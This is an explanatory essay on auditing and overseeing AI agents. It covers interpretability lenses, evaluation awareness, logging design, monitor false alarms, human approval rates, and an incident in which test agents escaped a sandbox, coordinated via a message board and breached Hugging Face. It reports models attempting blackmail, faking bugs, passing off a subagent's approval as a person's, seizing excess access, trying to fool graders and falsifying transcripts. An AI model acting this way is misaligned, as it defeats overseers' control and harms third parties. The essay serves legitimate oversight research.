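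With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which had a helper model write many varied passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals. Tools that read or altered activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% among models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confession. They made hardly any difference for models that had the same training against confession but had learned from demonstrations. One of these tools, meant to push the target towards honesty, lowered overall success to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal relevant evidence without helping, because the investigator rarely used the tool or could not tell the relevant evidence from the rest of its output.

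Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On two of three tests with planted secrets, the trained model matched or beat the best methods that worked without internal access. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this tool and two others on behaviours that arose naturally, none helped an AI predictor judge whether editing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did just as well with the transcript alone. The researchers suggest that a planted secret stands out because it is unrelated to the conversation, whereas a natural behaviour is usually caused by an ordinary part of the prompt.

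The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. In Rahman's case, such a tool might report that the model had registered an unusual name and was about to refuse, but not whether the name led to the refusal. An auditor could use the report to decide what to change in a rerun.

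### Words the model has not written

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a cheaper way to read activations. Their Jacobian lens turns the activations at a given point into a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. To build it, they used a thousand texts to measure how small changes in the activations at one layer affect the values at the final layer, and averaged the results into a table of numbers, J. Leaving out some rescaling, the calculation is

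word scores = W × J × h

where h stands for the activations at that layer and W is the table the model itself uses to turn final values into words. The averaging matters because it picks out what the activations would tend to make the model say across many contexts, even if the model never says it in this one.

In a test built to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the lens showed "leverage" and "scandal" while the model was reading emails about an executive's affair, before it had written anything. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to find a bug in some software, failed, and decided to invent one. The lens showed "panic" as the model decided this and "fake" just before it described the change. Opus 4.6 also had a subagent approve an action and then presented the approval as a person's, and the lens showed "fraud". Detecting this kind of deception would matter to a bank whose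 agent needs a manager's approval for payments.

But the lens does not show who is committing the fraud. When Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, the lens also showed "fake" and "fraud", because the model had recognised that somebody was trying to deceive it. An alarm triggered by those words would therefore flag agents that spot fraud as well as agents that commit it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens shows a collection of concepts but not how they relate to each other. It also works poorly for ideas that have no single-word name, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader.

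The lens may miss practised behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues found that models perform many automatic tasks without using the internal states that the lens reads, and they warn that a harmful habit could become automatic in the same way. They therefore recommend using the lens to pick out transcripts for people to review, and do not claim that it is enough on its own. Their case studies give no false alarm rate for everyday use.

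They tried the lens on the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please its graders. The words "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words even when a user had only asked for 17 times 23, and neither appeared for a comparison model without the hidden objective. They already knew which words to look for, but an auditor who didn't would have had to notice them among unremarkable ones such as "assistant" and "chat".

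Another experiment compared saved versions of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lists for an uncorrupted version contained almost no words such as "trick" and "secretly". These words appeared after training on documents that described ways to cheat, became more frequent after the model had earned rewards for coding, and became less frequent after safety training. An investigator can use such evidence to trace a disposition to a stage of training, and so to the people who designed that stage. This requires access to the developer's saved versions, which a bank that rents a model does not have.

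### The polygraph

People have also tried to read each other's internal signals. A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, on the theory that lying produces measurable stress. After allegations of espionage at US weapons laboratories, the Department of Energy commissioned a review of polygraph testing. According to the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the tests could tell lies from truth at rates well above chance when examiners asked about a specific, known event, but were too inaccurate for screening employees. The full report, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), calls the overall evidence "scanty and scientifically weak".

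Screening is harder partly because spies are rare. In the report's example, 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a fairly accurate test. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 loyal employees also fail, but if they raise it until only about 40 loyal employees fail, 8 spies pass. The questions can also be unclear. The National Research Council points out that an employee asked whether he has ever mishandled secrets may not know what would count, so he may believe he is lying when his answer is true.

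Probes for deception in AI systems face both problems. A bank that screened every agent run would be looking for rare cases, and whoever trained the probe would have had to decide which examples counted as deception. The evidence has a similar gap, because researchers have tested many of these tools on models with one planted secret, which resembles asking about a known crime, while a bank would use them to look for any kind of misconduct.

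Reading a model has advantages over reading a person. A polygraph records signs of stress such as sweating, which innocent people also show, whereas a probe reads activations, the values from which the model computes its next word. Researchers can alter activations and observe the effect, repeat a test on fresh copies, and measure a tool's errors on any number of models built with known secrets. These advantages should make progress easier, but they do not validate today's tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) reports that in October 2006 the department stopped using polygraphs to screen people without specific cause. That policy suggests using probes cautiously, to follow up suspicions that already have some other basis.

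### When a model recognises the test

Reruns and planted temptations are tests, and a model may behave differently in a test than in real work. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise an emissions test, but a language model can recognise a test without anyone intending it to, because its training data includes a lot about AI testing and tests often look artificial.

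*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses three methods to measure whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. A second model reads the transcript and scores how openly the tested model says so. Researchers also train a probe on activations from real conversations and standard tests to detect recognition that the model does not state. They then strengthen or weaken the direction the probe found and see what changes.

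The measures do not necessarily agree. A probe may respond to the format of an exam question even when the model has not recognised that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which varies a prompt's format separately from its purpose, compared results across several experiments on open models and found only one pair significantly correlated. Percentages from different methods should therefore not be compared directly.

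Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the evaluation awareness a model stated in its reasoning had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. In 2026, Anthropic also examined the internals of its model Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, the internal evidence suggested that the model considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The model expressed awareness in 1.1% of individual turns in those conversations, and another 6.5% had only internal signs of it. Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness.

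Later reports are less precise but mostly agree with the earlier ones. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.8's tendency to reason about how it would be graded appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour. In June, Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", and it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that such reports underestimate the problem. It adds that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

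A model's awareness that it is being tested sometimes affects its conduct. Gurnee and colleagues ran the blackmail test 180 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model never attempted blackmail. Its reasoning identified the situation as a test in 71% of runs. They then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" from its activations and ran the test another 180 times. The model now mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 7% (13 runs). In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test only partly explained its good behaviour.

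The 7% is not a reliable estimate of what the model would do in a real office, because removing these directions may have disturbed other parts of its reasoning. A similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. Anthropic, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, offers two explanations. The model may behave worse when it believes a situation is real, or asking whether a situation is real may be part of how it recognises misuse. If the second is right, the experiment removed a safeguard that would also work in real use.

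A made-up example shows how much evaluation awareness can weaken a clean result. A bank is offered an AI agent that it thinks is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe agent never diverts money, while an unsafe one diverts it in 20% of the runs it takes to be real but never when it recognises a test. The bank runs 20 tests, and the agent diverts no money in any of them.

| Share of tests the unsafe agent recognises | Chance that it passes all 20 | Chance, after 20 clean tests, that the agent is unsafe |
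|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| Half | 12% | 11% |
| 90% | 67% | 40% |

In the last case, the bank has learned little. The table also applies only if the agent's chance of recognising one test doesn't depend on whether it recognises the others. If every test contains the same giveaway, running more of them won't help.

OpenAI reported a result of this kind for GPT-6 Astra. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the rate as 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra. But *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another forum critique, points out that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. This doesn't prove that Astra behaved well only because of the grading, since a model might think about grading in any exercise that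 looks like an exam. Still, the 0% is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it appears. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as the AI news publication Transformer reported. OpenAI added a similar caution to its safety report six days after publishing it.

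People also behave better when they are observed, but that is usually the purpose of observing them. The Indonesian officials who expected an audit stole less from the road that auditors were going to examine. A developer, by contrast, tests a model before release to predict what it will do afterwards, when it may detect no sign of a test. If the bank's agent could never tell a test from real use and treated every payment as a possible test, its awareness of testing would do no harm and might even deter misconduct.

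Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI also compared Astra and Sol in a simulation that used more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. Such tasks probably look more like ordinary use than a staged temptation does, although they contain fewer occasions for rare and serious misconduct. Anthropic now rates the risk that misaligned models cause catastrophic harm as "low" rather than "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, a reason it also discussed in its August 2026 Risk Report.

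## Observation of deployed systems: logs, alarms and human reviewers

Once the bank's agent handles real payments, nobody knows in advance which ones are bad. The bank relies on people or software monitoring the payments to stop the £48,000, and on what its systems recorded at the time to investigate it later.

### One entry in a log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor must be able to establish from an agent's log: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the record can be trusted. Guidance in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning. At the bank, the log entry for the agent's change to the supplier's account number might look like this:

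| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Acting for | Payments manager, Leeds branch, who told the agent at 09:00 to clear the day's requests |
| Agent | Payments agent, run 8812 |
| Model | Developer, model name and exact version |
| Standing instructions | Version 14 |
| Context | Message received at 10:02, with the sender's full address; list of earlier payees |
| Tool call | Change the supplier's account from the one ending 3310 to the one ending 7702 |
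| Result | Payment system accepted the change |
| Approval | None (the bank requires one only above £50,000) |
| Time | 10:04:31 |

An investigator can tell that the message was fake by comparing the sender's address with the customer's real one. The investigator can also read version 14 of the instructions to find out whether anyone told the agent to telephone first. The bank can rerun the decision if it has the exact model version and the same context.

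If the first line is missing, the remaining lines still show what happened technically, but they trace the action back only as far as run 8812. The investigator could still find whoever wrote the instructions or set the £50,000 limit, but those people made general choices, and nothing would show who gave this task to this agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this an attribution gap. The agent's credential is valid and every formal check succeeds, yet nobody can connect the action to a task that a human authorised. The paper describes such an action as more dangerous than one without a valid credential, because it looks legitimate.

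It is easy to design a log that doesn't identify the person behind an agent's action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, warns that responsibility can become unclear when one agent delegates to another, and offers a sample record to prevent this. Its twelve fields include the identities of both agents, the task, the permissions and the outcome, but none names a person. The workflow number might lead to one if the company also records who started each workflow. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, requires every entry to list the whole chain, from the person or organisation that made the original request through each agent that passed it on. It also distinguishes the agent that chose the action from the agent that carried it out.

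A missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however long the log is. Suppose the bank requires a telephone call before any change of account number, but its log has no field for calls. An auditor then can't tell an agent that skipped the call from one that made it. Nian and colleagues state this formally. Let π be a rule and L the log. If π depends on some field, and that field is absent from every step that could help to decide the matter, then

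π(L) = ⊥

where ⊥ means "undecidable", as opposed to "complied" or "violated". As they admit, this is not a deep result. But it does mean that somebody has to read the bank's rules before designing the log.

Logs also need to record failed attempts. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent rewords the message, and a person approves the second version. If the log shows only the sent email, a reviewer can't tell whether it was an ordinary message or a successful way round the check.

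Under the Singapore guidance, the log should also cover how retrieved information influenced the agent's decisions. A program can't record that influence directly, the way it records a tool call. The log can include the fraudster's message and whatever the model wrote about it, but the experiments with planted hints showed that a model's text often leaves out something that influenced it.

A complete log is still weak evidence if the bank can edit it. Nian and colleagues rank protection against such edits on four levels. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system only allows new entries to be added. At the third, each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous entry, so altering an old entry invalidates every later code. A bank that controls the whole log could still recalculate all the codes after a change, so the top level uses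 digital signatures, which let an outsider check the record without relying on the system that produced it. In their tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so the protection need not slow the agent much.

### Telling one agent from another

The log entry identifies the run as well as the model, because a hundred copies of the payments agent may be working at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) compares this to aviation, where an identifier picks out a particular Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of its type. The bank can use the run number to find the instructions and messages behind this payment, and the model version to find other agents that may share the weakness.

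*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) begins with how people already oversee those who act for them. Employers supervise staff and review their performance, and shareholders rely on audits, reports and the power to dismiss directors. For AI agents, the paper proposes identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The measures would apply to agents in use, since the same underlying system can behave differently once a deployer gives it new tools or instructions. The paper does not call for immediate adoption, because the measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the companies that hold the data.

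Identifiers would be most useful for tracking agents across companies. Today a program often uses a digital pass called an OAuth token to access a service. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), such a token can't link an agent's activity at one company to its activity at another, or link subagents to the agent that created them. A shared identifier could do both, and would let a company block a harmful agent without blocking all the others. But attackers could also use it to single out particular agents and their users.

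An identifier doesn't settle who should answer for what the agent did. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning accountability to named roles before anything goes wrong, such as the owner of a system or the person with authority to approve its actions. That seems sensible for the bank, which would otherwise have to look for a single decisive act that may not exist. But the role should go to somebody who can change the agent's permissions. Otherwise the bank will have created another moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

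### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, using public information and correspondence with developers. Only 7 publish stable details that let websites recognise them, namely the internet addresses they use and the line of text that tells a site which program is visiting. Six use text resembling the Chrome browser's and ordinary home or local addresses, so their visits look like a person's. For 21, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI system.

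Only ChatGPT Agent attaches a digital signature to each request. A website can check the signature against a published key to prove which product sent the request, which a line of text can't do because anyone can copy it. The signature doesn't identify the user the agent was acting for.

The records available to users vary. Ten agents provide detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six show summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve provide no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. The researchers found no documented way to stop four agents that run autonomously.

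These counts measure public documentation, and a company may have controls it doesn't describe there. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four developers replied with substantive comments. Some products have probably changed since. Still, a bank choosing an agent must rely on much the same public information, at least until it negotiates a contract.

Surveys of deployers support the same conclusion but deserve less weight. *Authorization Architectures* cites a 2026 survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The survey carries the names of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Strata, a company that sells identity software and so has an interest in alarming results. The paper infers that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent in about three quarters of deployments.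 That inference is too strong, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine out of ten environments would also fall outside the 28%.

### Records in different hands

Even if everyone keeps good records, each party may have too few of them to monitor a system on its own. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) describes a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and pull their credit histories. Storing every reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents would become impractically expensive. Even if the bank paid for it, the data would still be scattered among companies that do not share it.

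The developer has a limited view of what an agent does. Anthropic says in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from business customers into sessions. It can see that an agent asked to change an account number, but may be unable to connect that request to the message the agent read two minutes earlier. The bank can see the whole run but not the model's internals, and the payment service sees only the calls that reach it.

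Anthropic analysed 998,481 tool calls from customers, using Claude to classify them. About 80% seemed to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. These are the company's own figures, and Anthropic warns that Claude often classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the financial trades in the sample were real or simulated.

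The same analysis found some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. This drop is expected because long tasks have more steps to approve, but it means people are less involved in the tasks where an agent has more chances to make mistakes.

Developers have fuller records of agents that work inside their own companies. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that examines each action proposed by the company's coding agent, Claude Code, before the agent carries it out. The company says the check stopped three harmful actions by its internal agents. One agent, unable to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public site. Another was about to shut down processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster. A third, asked to set up read-only access to billing data,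 tried to get full administrative control. An observer who saw only the request for billing access would have had no reason to worry, so the check had to compare the action with the instruction.

All three examples are successes chosen by the company that sells the product, and they don't show how many harmful actions the check missed. Srikumar and Nguyen mention a failure at Meta in March 2026, when an internal agent exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours before anyone caught it. Monitoring with a two-hour delay is too slow to stop a payment that clears in seconds, so it would work more like an audit.

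### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions, ten of them harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, a tenth of the 1% false alarm rate in the earlier bank example.

- True alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000
- Review time at five minutes each: 1,009.5 × 5 ≈ 5,050 minutes, or about 84 hours

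One reviewer therefore needs two working weeks to find nine or ten harmful sessions, and about 105 of every 106 alerts are false alarms. If the million sessions all take place in one day, the company needs ten or eleven people reading alerts full time. If the monitor's errors are independent, the chance that it catches all ten harmful sessions is only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

A better detection rate would hardly change the workload, because almost all of it comes from harmless sessions. For half the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000.

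Srikumar and Nguyen suggest that companies borrow from cybersecurity, where defenders could not keep every record either. One of their examples is sampling, such as logging one in every thousand packets of network traffic. Sampling can show what agents usually do without storing much data, but it is nearly useless for finding rare harm. If ten sessions were harmful, a random sample of one session in a thousand would have a 99% chance of missing all ten.

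Srikumar and Nguyen's main proposal, to monitor most heavily where the stakes are highest, works better here. If only 50,000 of the million sessions involve moving money or changing account details, and all ten harmful ones are among them, the same monitor raises about 50 false alarms instead of 1,000, and review takes about five hours. But Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that restricting agents' abilities isn't enough, because some failures are unpredictable. Such failures also make it hard to decide in advance which agents need little monitoring. One of their examples is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an attacker's email could make the assistant give away a user's files. A company might well have classed an assistant that reads email as low-risk.

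Running a light check on every session, then a check that uses more computation on those it flags, reduces this problem. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic used this arrangement to cut the extra computation required by one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1%. The second check can also clear some false alarms before they reach a person. But it doesn't run on sessions that the first check passed, so it can't catch anything the first check missed.

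### Whether people look before they approve

When a monitor raises an alert, someone has to decide what to do about it, and many policies rely on that person. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, since they often miss an algorithm's mistakes and override it when it is right. Worse, having a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe and lets the agency that adopted it shift blame to the reviewer. Green recommends that the agency first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

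Green wrote about government algorithms that advise officials, but recent measurements of coding agents also fit his argument. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's February analysis found that new users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That approach may suit software, which a user can run and test, but it is less reassuring for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone can see a problem.

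By August, Anthropic had become more skeptical of manual approval. It reported that users approved 97% of permission requests and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off. A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself, since most requests are harmless, so the company also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

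Anthropic had a commercial interest in these results, which it published to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than an engineer whose own database was at risk. The announcement also doesn't include the automated check's false alarm rate. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline within a session is what one would expect after people approve fifty harmless requests in a row.

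Another of the company's figures suggests that the form of the question matters. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. A plan gives the reader something to disagree with, so the bank might get more useful judgments from its payments manager by asking her whether the agent may accept new account numbers by email than by asking her to approve several hundred payments one at a time.

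AI agents also give a company's reviewers more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. It covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

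The company coped mainly by handing review to software. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

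It is less clear that this did any damage. The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise, and He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, though they point out that such measures miss security flaws and code that becomes hard to maintain. Changes with AI involvement were just as likely to get a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. The problem therefore seems to have been the total volume of work rather than less careful review of AI-written code. The study covered only one company, which had generous budgets for AI tools and a public target to meet.

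Public software projects show a similar but less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate for changes with such traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes made by a person with an AI tool closed without explicit review. AI-assisted contributions from people with little stake in the code were approved faster than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for changes written by humans alone.

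Silent approvals make accountability harder because they look the same in a log as careful ones. "Approved by J. Smith, 10:04:33" identifies a person, but if the request reached her screen only two seconds earlier, the entry is better evidence of the bank's procedure than of her judgment. A log should therefore record when the reviewer received the request and what she could see, as well as her decision. It should also show whether a person or an automated check gave the approval, which matters more as companies replace human reviewers with automated checks.

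A bank can also test its reviewers by slipping known frauds into the queue of alerts and counting how many they stop. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by projecting images of fictional weapons onto their screens. If the bank's reviewers stop one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the bank should not cite their approval as a safeguard. Reviewers who know that some alerts are tests may also look more carefully at all of them, which in this case would be welcome.

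## Incident reports: what the records showed and who answered

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so the incident is a test of both the monitors that raise alerts and the people who respond to them. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published the results of an outside inquiry. In a second case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website. That intrusion did little damage but took much longer to come to light.

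At each stage, the failure could have occurred because nobody could interpret the machine, because it had no monitor, or because people knew enough to act and did not. Better management could solve all of these problems except the first.

### Warnings before the breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had also switched off the safeguards its products use to block dangerous hacking. Agents could still install software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model, and agents stuck on those tasks looked for other ways to pass.

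In May, during earlier training runs, agents had started leaving messages for one another in Artifactory, which OpenAI had not intended as a message board. By May 26, some had used it to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't explain what the team did next, and acknowledges only that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

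On June 27, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This is the clearest case of people who knew and did not act, since the monitor had worked and the responders had understood much of what it found. But the decision was easier to make than it now looks, because a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so the alert may well have seemed like a false alarm.

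The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on July 4. After another alert the next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. This time they took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew about and reported the flaw to the company that makes Artifactory. But they treated the problem as a flaw to patch, and cyber tests resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of the message board or did not grasp its significance, although the on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier.

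The patch held for about two days. By July 8, agents had found another way onto the internet, and on July 10 one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. The breach lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's report records no alert during those days, although the agents' written reasoning was often explicit. One agent wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". OpenAI already had monitors that read chains of thought, but used them mainly on employees' use of coding agents rather than on research work such as ExploitGym. The failure at this stage was a missing monitor, and people had decided where monitors were used. Srikumar and Nguyen's advice to monitor most heavily where the stakes are highest would probably have covered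 a hacking test with its safeguards switched off.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19, OpenAI's cybersecurity tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, and staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. They did not connect the two events until July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI's monitoring therefore never detected the Hugging Face breach itself. The company discovered its role while investigating a different intrusion, seven days after the breach ended.

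Opacity was more of a problem during training. OpenAI later reread the reasoning from earlier training runs and found that cheating had increased over time and training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. It is harder to explain why a habit of cheating on exercises grew into an attack on another company, and the answer may lie partly in weights that nobody can interpret. The on-call staff were able to stop the run on June 27 without that explanation.

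### A monitor tested in hindsight

OpenAI has since extended its reasoning monitors to training and testing. It claims that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the team would have had enough time to stop the runs, which would support the case for reading chains of thought.

However, OpenAI made this claim itself after studying the incident closely, and it says that hindsight has improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. A monitor that catches a known incident may miss the next one if it looks different. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the system, so it is unclear how many other alerts the team would have received that week.

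An alert also has to lead someone to act, and on June 27 one reached the right people but nothing was stopped. OpenAI's new procedure may therefore matter as much as the new monitor. OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, runs continued unless responders had a reason to stop them. The change should help if false alarms are rare. If most alerts are harmless, the pauses will delay researchers' work, and staff will be under pressure to find alerts false.

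### Six days at OpenAI

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, carried out the outside inquiry, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their evidence included about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free API credits for running OpenAI's models.

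The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI's account is that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. According to METR, they seemed mainly to want information about the program that scored their answers. They believed it would check whether they had used the permitted method, and they hoped to fool that check, but OpenAI had never switched one on. The investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to establish the motive, because the logs of their actions alone would have fitted either account.

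The volume of evidence was a serious obstacle. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. A two-million-token transcript contains roughly 1.5 million words and would take a person about 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take one full-time reader about 65 years.

The investigators therefore handed most of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

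The analysis agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied but could not rule it out. A bank investigating an employee would not normally ask a colleague of his to summarise the evidence, but without AI analysis, three people could not have examined most of this material.

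### What the inquiry left out

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the inquiry. Six covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had hidden their actions or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the sighting in May and the alert on July 19.

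The outside review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs. The decision on June 27 falls within the review's dates, but none of its seven questions covers it. The outsiders therefore examined only what the machines did. The only account of what OpenAI's people did comes from OpenAI, and no outsider has checked it. For anyone who thinks that responsibility rests with people, what those people did matters more than what the machines did.

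OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from chains of thought, so they paraphrased others. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also say they worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, although they stand by their findings. These admissions make the report more credible, but they also show the weakness of an inquiry that depends on an invitation. That weakness is one argument for giving outside investigators a standing right of access.

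### How far to trust a transcript

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so a transcript alone is not proof. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI reported that no attempt it observed had altered the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, and neither report settles the matter because METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication.

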